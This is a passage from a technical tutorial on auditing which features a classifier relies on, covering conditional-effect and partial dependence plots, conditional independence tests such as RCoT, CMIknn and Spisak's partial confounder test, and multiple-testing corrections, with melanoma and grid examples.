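When a good classifier's average score doesn't vary with the feature within either class, the plot shows two flat curves far apart. The distance between the curves reflects the classifier's accuracy, and their slopes reflect how its average score depends on the feature within each class.

If the curves rise in parallel, the score increases with the feature by the same amount in both classes. Curves that are parallel in log-odds may not be parallel in probability, because the same shift in log-odds changes a score near 0.5 more than a score near 1.

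If only one curve rises, the classifier may be combining the feature with something that only one class has. For example, a network may respond to a lesion's colours only when the border is ragged. Alternatively, the outputs for the flat class may be saturated, which will be visible in the log-odds plot, or the class may have so few inputs that its band is wide enough to fit the other curve's slope. An auditor should rule out saturation and too few inputs before concluding that the classifier treats the classes differently.

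The curves for different classes can also slope in opposite directions. If sharper photographs make a network more confident, the average output from blurred to sharp pictures might rise from 0.70 to 0.86 for melanomas and fall from 0.30 to 0.14 for benign lesions. The equal-weight average of the two classes would be 0.50 at both ends, so it would miss the change of 0.16 in each class. This is the main reason not to average over classes.

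Curves with opposite slopes cross only if the classifier does badly at some values of the feature. At the crossing point, melanomas and benign lesions have the same average score, and beyond it benign lesions score higher on average. A crossing is therefore worth reporting as a failure of accuracy, whatever its cause.

Effects can still cancel within a class, so the network that uses the contrast between lesion and skin can have flat curves within each diagnosis. A curve can also stay flat while the spread of the scores changes. Cattaneo and colleagues showed four datasets with identical binned plots but very different scatter. Plotting the individual scores faintly behind the curves, or adding curves for their 10th and 90th percentiles, will reveal some of these cases.

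The curves also don't show how the output would change if one lesion became darker, because each point averages a different set of lesions. A rise from 0.70 to 0.86 can be interpreted causally only under the assumptions that justified holding the annotation fixed.

### When the annotation is a number

When the annotation is continuous, such as an intelligence test score, few inputs share the same value. The auditor could draw one curve for each narrow band of scores, but bands that are too wide can make the output falsely appear to depend on the feature.

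The alternative is a regression. Cattaneo and colleagues recommend a model that, in this setting, is

Ŷ = μ(X) + γY + error,

where μ can have any shape and γ is a number. The plot shows μ(x), the part of the score that goes with the feature at a given annotation. If the score doesn't follow the annotation in a straight line, the model needs further terms such as Y². Without them, μ will absorb some of the effect of Y.

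A common shortcut is to regress both the feature and the score on the annotation and then plot the score residuals against the feature residuals. Cattaneo and colleagues show that this generally gives the wrong shape if μ is curved and the feature is correlated with the annotation. For example, suppose X = Y + U, where Y and U are independent standard normal variables, and a model adds 0.2 to its score whenever X is above 0. The true curve is a single step. After the shortcut, the horizontal axis shows U instead of X. X is above 0 for 16% of inputs with U = −1 and for 84% of inputs with U = 1. The plot therefore rises gradually and shows no step, which would mislead anyone looking for a threshold.

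The regression still forces the feature's effect to be the same at every annotation. To look for opposite slopes, the auditor can fit a smooth surface m(x, y) and draw slices through it, say at test scores of 85, 100 and 115. The auditor can read these slices like the curves for separate classes, but they require more data, particularly for rare combinations of feature and annotation.

### Plots that change one input of a model

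Most plots of feature effects are made by changing one of the model's inputs and recomputing its output, without using the annotation. We can write the model as f(X, C), where X is the input of interest and C is all the others.

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, which Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced, has one curve per case:

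x ↦ f(x, cᵢ).

It keeps the other inputs of case i at their observed values cᵢ while x runs over a range. A partial dependence plot, an older method by the statistician Jerome Friedman, averages these curves:

PD(x) = E[f(x, C)], estimated by (1/n) Σᵢ f(x, cᵢ).

The average can hide opposite effects, as an average over classes can. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a model to 156 patients in a trial of two treatments for depression. The partial dependence plot was flat, as if treatment made no difference to the predictions. But in the individual curves, switching treatment changed the prediction by between −3 and +3 points on a standard depression scale, a clinically important range. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with cognitive therapy and unmarried patients with the drug paroxetine.

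If all the individual curves are parallel, the input doesn't interact with the others in the model. If every curve is flat, changing that input alone doesn't change the output for any of the cases over the range plotted. Individual curves give more direct evidence than a conditional-effect plot, so auditors should use them when X is an input, such as a patient's age in a model that reads medical records.

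Both methods can feed the model combinations of inputs that never occur. Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, fitted a decision tree to 200 cases in which two inputs were almost equal. To find the partial dependence at 0.2 for one input, the method pairs 0.2 with every observed value of the other, including values near 1. The tree had no training data there and its predictions were far too high, so the curve was wrong.

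A marginal plot, or M plot, avoids this by averaging only over cases that have the feature value in question:

M(x) = E[f(X, C) | X = x].

This is the raw curve from the three-bin example. A conditional-effect plot is therefore an M plot drawn separately for each annotation, and it shares part of an M plot's main weakness. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) explains that an M plot may show an effect for a feature the model doesn't use, because other inputs change along with that feature. Holding the annotation fixed removes only the part of this effect that comes from the annotation.

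Apley and Zhu proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid both the unrealistic combinations and the mixing of effects:

ALE(x) = ∫ E[∂f(z, C)/∂z | X = z] dz − constant,

where the integral runs from the smallest value of the feature up to x. In practice, the method sorts the cases into narrow bins. For each case it moves X from the lower edge of its bin to the upper edge, leaves the other inputs alone and records the change in output. It averages these changes within each bin and adds up the averages from left to right. In the example with the decision tree, the result was close to the true effects of both inputs. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, the ALE curve for how warm it felt peaked at about 26°C and then fell, whereas partial dependence kept rising beyond 40°C. Both curves came from the same neural network, and the ALE curve is much easier to believe.

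All the methods so far leave open what should happen to inputs that X itself affects. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, answer this with a separate causal model of the inputs. Their total dependence plot shows

TD(x) = E[f(X, C) | do(X = x)],

where do(X = x) means setting X to x and letting everything that X affects change accordingly. In their example, school funding F depends on parental income P as 2P³ and graduates' starting salary is F − P², apart from noise. For a model that computes F − P² exactly, raising P from 0.5 to 1 lowers the predicted salary by 0.75 if funding stays fixed. If funding responds to income, the predicted salary rises by 1. Loftus and colleagues prove that partial dependence always gives the effect with the other inputs fixed, which they call the natural direct effect. The total effect is only as reliable as the causal model behind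 it.

An invented model shows how the plots differ. It takes two measurements of a lesion, its size and the raggedness of its border, and gives a score of 0.1 × raggedness, ignoring size. On average, a lesion's raggedness equals its size in millimetres. The last column shows how much each curve for size rises between 2 and 8 mm.

| Plot | What stays fixed as size changes | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | The border of one lesion | 0 for every lesion |
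| Partial dependence | The borders of the whole sample | 0 |
| M plot | Nothing | 0.6 |
| ALE | Each lesion's border, within narrow bins of size | 0 |
| Total dependence | Whatever size doesn't affect | 0.6 if growth is what makes borders ragged, 0 if size doesn't affect borders |
| Conditional effect | The diagnosis | 0 if average raggedness doesn't vary with size within a diagnosis |

### Why a lesion's symmetry needs a different plot

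On this example, the ICE, partial dependence and ALE plots do better than the conditional-effect plot. But they require replacing the value of X and running the model again, and image classifiers usually have no such input to replace. A 224 by 224 colour photograph gives a network 150,528 numbers, and none of them is the lesion's symmetry. The auditor calculates symmetry from the pixels.

One also cannot change a lesion's symmetry while holding the input pixels fixed, because the pixels determine the symmetry. Loftus and colleagues describe the same problem with a country's population, GDP and GDP per capita, where any two determine the third. Editing the pixels to make a lesion more symmetric would change its other properties too.

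Causal dependence plots can in principle handle a feature that isn't an input, a use Loftus and colleagues call a "causal bridge". The auditor adds the feature to the causal model, which determines how the actual inputs change with it. For symmetry, the causal model would have to specify how thousands of pixels change, which amounts to building a realistic image generator. The conditional-effect plot needs no such generator and uses no artificial images, but its causal interpretation depends on the assumptions behind holding the annotation fixed.

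### How accurate the curves are

*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) helps explain what is lost in this exchange. It splits the error of partial dependence and ALE curves into four parts. Model bias is the systematic difference between a trained model and the true relationship, and model variance is the difference due to the particular training sample. Estimation bias and estimation variance arise because the curve is computed from a limited number of cases.

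The estimation variance of partial dependence with n cases is proportional to 1/n. For ALE with K equally filled bins, it is roughly proportional to K/n, since each bin has only n/K cases. In one simulation with an overfitted model, using 250 validation cases instead of all 1,250 training cases raised the total variance from 0.086 to 0.112 for a partial dependence curve and from 1.02 to 4.66 for an ALE curve.

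The same K/n rule applies to a conditional-effect curve, where n is the number of inputs in one class. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, splitting 300 melanomas into 10 equal bins gives a standard error of 0.027 per bin, and splitting them into 100 bins gives 0.087. An empty bin does less harm here than in an ALE curve, where the height at each bin includes the changes from all the bins to its left.

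In another respect, the conditional-effect curve is noisier than an ALE curve or a centred partial dependence curve. Heiß and colleagues show that the estimation variance of those curves comes only from interactions between X and the other inputs. This is because both methods compare each case with itself, so the other differences between cases cancel. A conditional-effect curve compares different lesions in different bins, so everything that makes their scores vary adds noise, even if the classifier is additive.

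Another reason to keep training images out of the audit is that an overfitted classifier's scores on them lie close to 0 and 1, so the curves within each class will be nearly flat whatever features the classifier uses. The advice from Heiß and colleagues to compute partial dependence or ALE on the training data therefore doesn't carry over. They found that doing so caused negligible bias, even for overfitted models, and was often better because the training set is larger.

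They also recommend cross-validation, which trains several models on different parts of the data and averages their curves. It considerably reduced model variance for overfitted models. But the averaged curve describes a training procedure, and an audit usually concerns one finished product. Molnar and colleagues' distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty implies that resampling the evaluation cases is enough for a single product. Retraining is useful if a developer wants to know whether the next version is likely to show the same dependence.

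### Other meanings of "conditional effect"

"Conditional" has a different meaning in regression software. The function conditional_effects in brms, an R package for Bayesian regression, plots a model's predictions against one predictor while holding every other predictor at a chosen value. By default, it holds the other numerical predictors at their means and the categorical ones at a reference category.

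An auditor can still use it to draw the curves in this section by fitting a regression of the score on the feature, the annotation and their interaction. By default, though, a plot for the feature alone won't show a separate curve for each diagnosis. If the diagnosis is coded as a category, the plot will show only the reference class, perhaps the benign lesions. If the diagnosis is coded as 0 and 1, the plot will show predictions at the average diagnosis, such as 0.5, which no lesion has.

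The source code of brms lists marginal_effects as another name for the same function. In marginaleffects, a different R package, a marginal effect is a slope, and a plot of "conditional marginal effects" shows how that slope varies with another variable. A horizontal line at 0.05 on that plot means the outcome rises at the same rate everywhere, whereas a horizontal line on a conditional-effect plot as defined here means the average score doesn't change. Apley and Zhu also warn that "marginal plot" can mean either an M plot or a partial dependence plot.

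*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) adds another meaning. Its models can have several curves for one input, with the value of another input determining which applies. For example, one curve may apply when x₃ is above zero and another when it isn't. These curves are part of the model and show exactly how it computes its output. A curve conditional on the reference annotation can't be part of the classifier, which doesn't have the annotation when it scores a new image.

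## Statistical tests of dependence given the annotation

The curves in a conditional-effect plot are never perfectly flat, because any finite sample has some slope by chance. A conditional independence test measures how surprising the observed dependence would be if there were no real one. The null hypothesis is

Ŷ ⊥ X | Y,

where ⊥ means "is independent of". The test reduces the data to one number, the test statistic. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. An auditor who rejects the null hypothesis whenever p is at most 0.05 should have a false-positive rate of at most 5%. The test's power is the probability that it rejects when there really is a dependence.

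A plot of averages can provide evidence only against the weaker hypothesis of conditional mean independence, E[Ŷ | X, Y] = E[Ŷ | Y]. According to *Testing Conditional Mean Independence* (2026), statisticians have paid much less attention to tests of this hypothesis.

### Shuffling the feature within each class

When the annotation is a class label, the simplest valid test is to shuffle the feature values among inputs of the same class. Take six images, three per class:

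| Class | Feature values | Scores, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1, 2, 3 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 |
| Negative | 1, 2, 3 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |

The statistic is the sum, over all images, of the feature's distance from its class mean times the score's distance from its class mean. Dividing this sum by the number of images would give a covariance, but wouldn't change which shuffles produce the largest values. Each class contributes (−1)(−0.1) + 0 + (1)(0.1) = 0.2, so the statistic is 0.4.

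Within each class, the three feature values have six possible orders, which give 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. The two classes together have 6 × 6 = 36 shuffles, and only the observed one reaches a total of 0.4. If the score doesn't depend on the feature within either class, all 36 shuffles are equally likely, so the p-value is 1/36, or about 0.028. The test is valid for six images as well as for six thousand, and it doesn't assume normal distributions or a linear relationship. It does assume independent inputs, so several photographs of one patient need special treatment.

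This version of the test detects only scores that rise with the feature. If falling scores also count, the fully reversed order is just as extreme, and p becomes 2/36, or 0.056. Before seeing the data, the auditor should decide whether to count falling scores.

The choice of statistic determines which dependences the test can find. If the scores rose in one class and fell in the other, the two contributions would cancel to give a statistic of 0. Squaring each class's contribution before adding prevents this, but then four of the 36 shuffles tie for the largest value, so p is at least 0.11. Shuffling within classes keeps the false-positive rate correct for any statistic.

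With larger samples there are too many shuffles to list, so the auditor draws perhaps 999 at random and computes

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large) / 1,000.

The same procedure distinguishes the two melanoma classifiers from the introduction. For classifier A, every shuffle within diagnoses gives the same raw gap as the real data, 0.48, so p = 1. For classifier B, the shuffled gaps average 0.48 and typically differ from that by about 0.002. Almost no shuffle will come close to the real gap of 0.544, so p will be 0.001. Shuffling over all thousand lesions at once would instead test the raw association and reject for both classifiers.

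### Why a continuous annotation is harder

If an intelligence score is measured very finely, its values may never repeat, which leaves no examples with the same score to shuffle. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that this problem has no general solution. If a test's false-positive rate is at most 5% for every continuous distribution in which the null hypothesis is true, then its power is also at most 5% against every continuous distribution in which it is false. Such a test has no more power than one that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time.

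Shah and Peters showed that, for every real dependence given the annotation, there is a case of conditional independence that a given test can't tell apart from it. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how independence can look like dependence. Suppose the feature and the output each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of the annotation plus their own independent noise. They are independent given the annotation, but anyone who doesn't know to look at that digit will see a strong dependence that the annotation doesn't seem to explain.

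The theorem requires a continuous conditioning variable. Shah and Peters note that it still holds if the other two variables are discrete, but not if the conditioning variable takes only two values, because one can then test within each value and combine the results. The theorem therefore does not apply to class labels. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proves a stronger result for discrete annotations: some test controls its false-positive rate at every sample size and detects every dependence once the sample is large enough. An intelligence score in whole points is also discrete, but the guarantee is of little practical use if most scores occur only once or twice.

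For continuous annotations, one could require only that the false-positive rate approach 5% for each distribution as the sample grows. The ordinary t-test for a zero mean meets this weaker guarantee and still eventually detects every nonzero mean. Sutherland settled an open question by proving that no conditional independence test can do both for all continuous distributions. This result is less restrictive than Shah and Peters's theorem, because there are tests that have some power against every dependence and power approaching 100% against all those above a chosen strength.

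If the annotation is continuous, an auditor has to make an assumption, usually that inputs with similar annotations have similar distributions of feature and output. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) sorts the available tests into six families, which rely on different assumptions.

### Partial correlation and other tests on residuals

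Partial correlation is the oldest approach. The auditor fits one straight line that predicts the feature from the annotation and another that predicts the output from it, then correlates the two sets of residuals. For a partial correlation r in n inputs, the usual test, which *From Guess2Graph* (2025) applies to simulated data, computes

z = ½ √(n − 4) × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

and compares z with a standard normal distribution. With 100 inputs and r = 0.20, z is 1.99 and p is about 0.047.

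The partial correlation test assumes that all three variables are jointly normal, which implies straight-line relations. Suppose the annotation Y is standard normal, and the feature and output are each Y² plus separate noise with variance 1. A straight line in Y explains none of Y², so the residuals have a correlation of 2/3 even though the feature and output are independent given Y. The test also misses a score that falls and then rises with the feature. With two classes, a line through the class means always fits exactly, so the annotation no longer causes this false correlation, but the test still assumes normality unless the auditor gets the p-value by shuffling instead of from the formula.

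Shah and Peters's *generalised covariance measure* replaces linear regression with any regression method. It multiplies the two residuals for each input, averages the products and divides by their standard error. The product of the two regressions' mean squared errors has to shrink faster than 1/n, so one good regression can make up for a mediocre one. But a positive covariance at some annotation values can still cancel a negative one at others.

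Testing instead whether the residuals are fully independent can also go wrong. Shah and Peters give an example in which the feature is the annotation Y times one noise term and the output is Y times another. The residuals are uncorrelated, but both spread out as Y moves away from 0, so they tend to be large in magnitude together, and the test will reject a true null hypothesis.

### RCoT and conditional HSIC

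The randomized conditional correlation test (RCoT) looks for covariances between many curved functions of the feature and the output. Strobl, Visweswaran and Zhang (2017), in *Approximate Kernel-based Conditional Independence Tests for Fast Non-Parametric Causal Discovery*, introduced it as a faster substitute for the kernel conditional independence test (KCIT). It has four steps:

1. Transform the feature into a few random waves of the form √2 cos(wX + b), and do the same for the output and the annotation. Five waves each for the feature and the output are typical, with more for the annotation.
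2. Predict each feature wave and each output wave from the annotation waves by ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps its coefficients small.
3. Compute the covariance between the residuals for all 25 pairs of feature and output waves, and add up the squares.
4. Multiply by n and compare the result with a weighted sum of chi-squared variables, which is its approximate distribution under the null hypothesis.

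RCoT's running time grows in proportion to the sample size, whereas KCIT's grows with the cube of the sample size. RCoT assumes that the annotation waves can capture how the feature and the output vary with the annotation, and that the sample is large enough for the approximation in the last step. Like the generalised covariance measure, it averages over annotations, so opposite effects can cancel. It can also miss a pattern that none of the random waves detect, although five waves were enough in every case that Strobl and colleagues tried.

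The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) compares similarities. A function called a kernel rates how similar two inputs are in the feature, and another rates how similar they are in the output. After centring both sets of ratings, HSIC is large if pairs of inputs with similar features also tend to have similar outputs. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only under independence. Conditional HSIC extends this by removing what the annotation explains. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) compares it to the formula for normal variables,

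C(Ŷ, X | Y) = C(Ŷ, X) − C(Ŷ, Y) C(Y, Y)⁻¹ C(Y, X),

where each C is a covariance. The kernel version replaces these covariances with operators that cover many curved functions at once. To get a p-value when the annotation is continuous, one version groups inputs with similar annotations into clusters and shuffles within each cluster. Clusters that are too wide can cause false positives, just as overly broad bands of test scores can in a plot. With class labels, the classes can serve as clusters.

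Kernels also have a width, which determines how close two values must be to count as similar, and a poorly chosen width can hide a dependence. The name "conditional HSIC" is ambiguous. *Measures of Causality in Complex Datasets with application to financial data* (2014) defines a normalised version of the operator measure, while *On Distance and Kernel Measures of Conditional Independence* (2019) gives nearly the same name to a different quantity. An audit should therefore report which software produced its result.

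He and colleagues investigated why KCIT so often finds dependence that isn't there. They showed that a valid test with real power would be easy to construct if we knew the true averages of the transformed variables at each annotation. The false positives come from errors in estimating those averages. They also found that choosing a better kernel for the annotation increases power but can make the false positives worse. *Fourier Feature Methods for Nonlinear Causal Discovery* (2026) still describes KCIT as consistent against all alternatives, but Sutherland's theorem rules that out for any test that also controls its false-positive rate. Sutherland reports that one of KCIT's authors has acknowledged a gap in the original proof.

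### CMIknn

Runge (2017), in *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information*, proposed a test that involves no regression. Conditional mutual information is the average of

ln [ p(x, ŷ | y) / (p(x | y) p(ŷ | y)) ],

and it is zero exactly when the feature and output are independent given the annotation. CMIknn estimates it by counting neighbours. Suppose 100 inputs have an annotation close to a given input's, and 20 of them are also close in the feature and 20 in the output. Under independence, about 20 × 20 / 100 = 4 should be close in both. If 10 are, this input contributes roughly ln(10/4) = 0.92 to the average. (The actual estimator fixes the number of joint neighbours and uses a function close to the logarithm.)

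To compute the p-value, the test replaces each input's feature value with that of one of its nearest neighbours in the annotation, avoiding repeats where possible, and recomputes the estimate. This approximates shuffling within classes. It assumes neighbours have nearly the same distribution of the feature, so too large a neighbourhood causes false positives, while too small a one reduces power. Runge found that 5 to 10 neighbours usually worked well. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) studies such shuffles as a form of adaptive binning.

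In Runge's simulations with small samples, CMIknn kept its false-positive rate closer to the intended level than KCIT and RCoT did, and had similar or higher power. RCoT needed about 500 inputs with one conditioning variable and 1,000 with eight before its approximation was good. When the feature and output both oscillated rapidly with the annotation, RCoT rejected the true null hypothesis every time. But Runge designed CMIknn for continuous variables, and in one example with yes-or-no variables it rejected a true null hypothesis in 7% to 11% of runs instead of 5%.

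Audits often combine a continuous score with a class label. Averin and colleagues list tests for such mixed data among the open problems, and *Fourier Feature Methods* notes that one popular implementation of a test closely related to RCoT doesn't directly support discrete variables. An auditor with class labels can avoid this problem by shuffling within classes and using any of these measures as the test statistic.

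### Spisak's partial confounder test

Spisak designed his test for audits, including those with continuous annotations. The test assumes nothing about the distribution of the classifier's output, which can be oddly shaped, but it requires a model of how the feature depends on the annotation.

1. Fit a smooth curve that predicts the feature from the annotation, using a generalised additive model (GAM). The feature should be normally distributed around the curve, with the same standard deviation σ everywhere. For a categorical feature, such as the hospital, fit a multinomial logistic regression instead.
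2. Make a shuffled copy of the feature that respects this model. Pair up the inputs at random and decide for each pair whether to swap their feature values, then repeat with new pairs. The default is 50 rounds.
3. Compute R², the squared correlation between the output and the shuffled feature.
4. Repeat for 1,000 copies. The p-value is the share of copies with an R² at least as large as the real feature's.

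The odds of swapping inputs i and j are the likelihood of the feature values after the swap divided by their likelihood before it. For the normal model, this simplifies to

exp(−(xᵢ − xⱼ)(μᵢ − μⱼ) / σ²),

where μ is the value that the curve predicts. Suppose that, given their intelligence scores, two people should have head motion of 0.30 and 0.20 mm, and that the scanner recorded 0.35 and 0.15 mm. If σ is 0.10 mm, the odds are exp(−2) = 0.135, so a swap has a probability of about 12%. If both people had the same intelligence score, the odds would be even. The copies therefore keep the feature's relation to the annotation, but lose any further relation to the output.

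If the annotation is a class label, the normal model adds an unnecessary assumption. It may swap feature values between classes, which can be wrong if, say, melanomas vary more in darkness than benign lesions do. Shuffling within classes avoids this problem.

Spisak's mlconfound package also provides a full confounder test. Its null hypothesis is that the output is independent of the annotation given the feature, as it would be if a model predicted autism from head motion alone.

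| | Partial confounder test | Full confounder test |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | Ŷ ⊥ X \| Y | Ŷ ⊥ Y \| X |
| What to shuffle | The feature, using a model of X given Y | The annotation, using a model of Y given X |
| Statistic | R² between output and feature | R² between output and annotation |
| Meaning of a small p | The output depends on the feature beyond what the annotation explains | The output contains information about the annotation beyond what the feature explains |

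A small p-value is thus a bad sign in the partial test if the feature is unwanted, but a good sign in the full test. A model that uses both brain structure and head motion can have small p-values in both tests. The package also offers the partial test as a "generalization test" for features the auditor hopes to find in the output.

### How the partial test performed in simulations

Spisak simulated a standard normal annotation, a feature that depended on the annotation, and an output that also depended on the annotation. In some runs, the output depended on the feature too. He varied the strength of each relation, made some of the relations sigmoid (S-shaped), and made some of the noise non-normal.

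He compared false-positive rates by running each setting 1,000 times on 1,000 inputs, with no dependence on the feature. With that many runs, a test with a true rate of 5% could show a rate of up to 6.5% by chance, so he counted anything higher as a failure. Partial Spearman correlation, which replaces all values with their ranks before computing a partial correlation, failed with even slight departures from normality or linearity. Ranking doesn't make the relations exactly linear, so subtracting a straight-line fit leaves some of the annotation's influence in both residuals. In a sample of 1,000, even a small remainder can be statistically significant. An earlier version of the conditional permutation test, which models the feature with a straight line, also gave false positives for the sigmoid relation. The GAM version stayed within the 6.5% limit in these cases and failed only with extremely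 non-normal noise.

The power estimates used 100 runs per setting:

| Inputs | Share of output variance from the feature | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 4% | 94–100% |
| 500 | About 4% | 84–100% |
| 100 | About 12% | 75–98% |
| 50 | About 12% | At least 50% |

The test almost always detected features that contributed more than 25% of the variance, even with 50 inputs. With normal variables and linear relations, it had almost the same power as ordinary partial correlation, despite its added flexibility.

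These results are good, but the output in the simulations always changed linearly with the feature, which is the pattern R² measures best. An output that rises and then falls with the feature could have an R² near zero, and opposite slopes at different annotation values could cancel out. Spisak notes that the procedure works with any statistic, so an auditor who expects either pattern can replace R² with another measure.

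### Testing images instead of single numbers

All the examples so far use a feature that is a single number. Simnacher, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images*, test a whole image in two steps. A neural network converts the image into a shorter list of numbers, called an embedding, and a conditional independence test then checks whether the embedding is related to another variable. They derive conditions on how the network learns its embedding that keep the test valid, and networks trained on other data can satisfy these conditions. They applied the method to brain scans and behavioural traits in the UK Biobank, a large health database, and confirmed several earlier findings of no association.

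An auditor could use the method for features that are hard to measure, such as the texture of the skin around a lesion, although the paper doesn't audit classifiers. The auditor would crop the surrounding skin from the image and test whether the classifier's output depends on the crop given the diagnosis. Testing the entire image would be pointless because the classifier computes its output from that image. A positive result for the crop would not identify which property of the skin matters.

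The second step can use RCoT, CMIknn or a test based on prediction. A prediction-based test checks whether a model predicts the output better from the annotation and embedding together than from the annotation alone. Simnacher and colleagues warn that such tests often detect only changes in the mean. *Toward Scalable and Valid Conditional Independence Testing with Spectral Representations* (2025) uses learned representations, with the aim of making tests practical for larger and more complex data.

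### Interpreting large and small p-values

A large p-value doesn't show that the classifier doesn't use the feature. The sample may be too small. If the true partial correlation is 0.20 and the auditor has 50 inputs, a test of partial correlation will detect the dependence only about 28% of the time. The statistic may also not detect the kind of dependence that exists, or the classifier may use the feature in a way that leaves no dependence given the annotation, like the network that responds to contrast.

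A confidence interval is more informative than a test result alone. With 50 inputs and an observed partial correlation of 0.05, the 95% interval runs from about −0.23 to 0.33, so the data are consistent with a fairly strong dependence. To claim that any dependence is negligible, the auditor should decide beforehand what counts as negligible and check that the whole interval falls within that range.

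In a very large sample, a tiny effect can be highly significant. With 100,000 inputs, a partial correlation of 0.01 gives p = 0.002. If scores within a class have a standard deviation of 0.15, the score changes by 0.0015 when the feature changes by one standard deviation, which would hardly ever affect a decision. Large samples also make small violations of the causal assumptions significant. With enough lesions, any good test will detect the misleading gap of 0.03 that classifier A shows when 1% of diagnoses are wrong. Auditors should report the size of the effect in units of the score alongside the p-value.

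### Correcting for many features

An auditor who tests 20 independent features at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive if the output depends on none of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each feature needs a p-value of at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025. This limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee with more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m for m tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

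Limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the rejections, may be enough when screening many candidate features. For m features, the Benjamini-Hochberg method finds the largest rank k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and rejects the null hypothesis for the k features with the smallest p-values. If five features have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.30, Bonferroni rejects for one feature, Holm for two and Benjamini-Hochberg for four. Runge allowed a false discovery rate of 10% when he applied CMIknn to measurements of air pollution and weather.

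The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can be. With 999 shuffles it can't go below 0.001, so no feature could pass a Bonferroni correction for 100 features, which requires a p-value of 0.0005 or less. The auditor needs at least 1,999 shuffles, and preferably many more.

Measured features are often correlated, as a lesion's area and border length are, which makes the Bonferroni correction stricter than necessary. If the annotations are class labels, the auditor can instead shuffle complete sets of measurements among lesions of the same class. For each shuffle, the auditor subtracts class means and records the largest absolute correlation between any feature and the output. A feature's corrected p-value is the share of shuffles, again counting the observed data as one, in which this maximum is at least as large as the feature's observed absolute correlation.

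Running several tests on one feature and reporting only the smallest p-value inflates the false-positive rate. The tests can disagree, as they did on classifiers of cats and dogs, so the auditor should decide in advance which test to use or how to combine the results.

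## Experiments in which the used feature is known

Nobody knows for certain which features a typical trained network uses, so the result of an audit can't be checked. Researchers have therefore also tried conditional tests on artificial data, on networks simple enough to inspect fully, and on networks trained to learn a particular bias.

### Recovering the spread of a grid of numbers

In their 2019 paper, Reimers and colleagues used 8 by 8 grids of numbers. For each grid they drew a spread α and a centre β independently from a uniform distribution, then filled every cell with

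a = α × ε + β,

where ε is a new draw from the standard normal distribution for each cell. The task is to recover α from the 64 numbers, so α is the reference annotation. The two measured features are the grid's sample mean and its sample standard deviation. Reimers and colleagues audited four estimators:

- F1 computes the sample standard deviation and returns it.
- F2 is a small convolutional neural network, trained on 20,000 labelled grids.
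- F3 is a linear formula, a weighted sum of the 64 cells, also fitted to 20,000 labelled grids.
- F4 is an "oracle" that ignores the grid and returns the true α.

The right answers are clear for F1, which uses only the standard deviation, and for F4, which uses neither feature. F3 can't use the standard deviation, because no weighted sum of the cells can compute it. All four estimators processed the same 10,000 new grids, and a conditional independence test checked each feature given α, at a significance level of 0.01.

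| Estimator | Mean squared error | p-value for the mean | p-value for the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, standard deviation | 0.0026 | 0.5137 | 0.0014 |
| F2, neural network | 0.0153 | 0.4576 | 0.0091 |
| F3, linear formula | 0.0840 | 0.0052 | 0.3710 |
| F4, oracle | 0 | 0.0591 | 0.0728 |

At that level, F1 and F2 depend on the standard deviation, F3 depends on the mean, and F4 depends on neither. This agrees with everything we knew about the estimators beforehand.

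The oracle shows why the test has to condition on the annotation. It returns α without using the grid, but a grid's standard deviation is usually close to α. If α runs from 0 to 1, the correlation between the oracle's output and the standard deviation is about 0.98 over all grids. An auditor who looked only at this correlation would conclude that the oracle relies heavily on the standard deviation. Among grids with the same α, the oracle's output is constant, so it can't depend on any feature.

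(The range from 0 to 1 is an inference from F1's error. The standard deviation of 64 normal draws has an error variance of about α²/126, which averages 0.0026 over that range.)

Always guessing 0.5 over the same range would give a mean squared error of 0.083, so F3 learned nothing useful. The mean contains no information about α, yet F3 depends on it. Reimers and colleagues point out that the audit helps explain why F3 failed and suggests that it might do even worse on grids with very different means.

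The p-values are less impressive than the pattern. The network's 0.0091 is only just below the threshold, and after Holm's correction for eight tests at the 5% level, the findings for F1 and F3 would remain significant but the network's would not. F1's 0.0014 is also strangely large. F1's output is the standard deviation, so their partial correlation given α is exactly 1, and a partial correlation test on 10,000 grids would give a p-value of practically zero. The test that Reimers and colleagues chose must have been much less sensitive. They also give only one p-value for each case, which doesn't show how often the test would be wrong in repeated experiments.

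A more basic limitation is that the grids satisfy the method's assumptions by construction. The sample mean and standard deviation of normally distributed numbers are independent. Within a given α, the two features therefore have no common cause, as the causal derivation requires. If the cells had a skewed distribution, as waiting times do, grids with a high mean would also tend to have a high standard deviation at the same α. F1's output would then depend on the mean, and a sensitive test would wrongly suggest that F1 uses the mean.

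### A box, a cross and a single kernel

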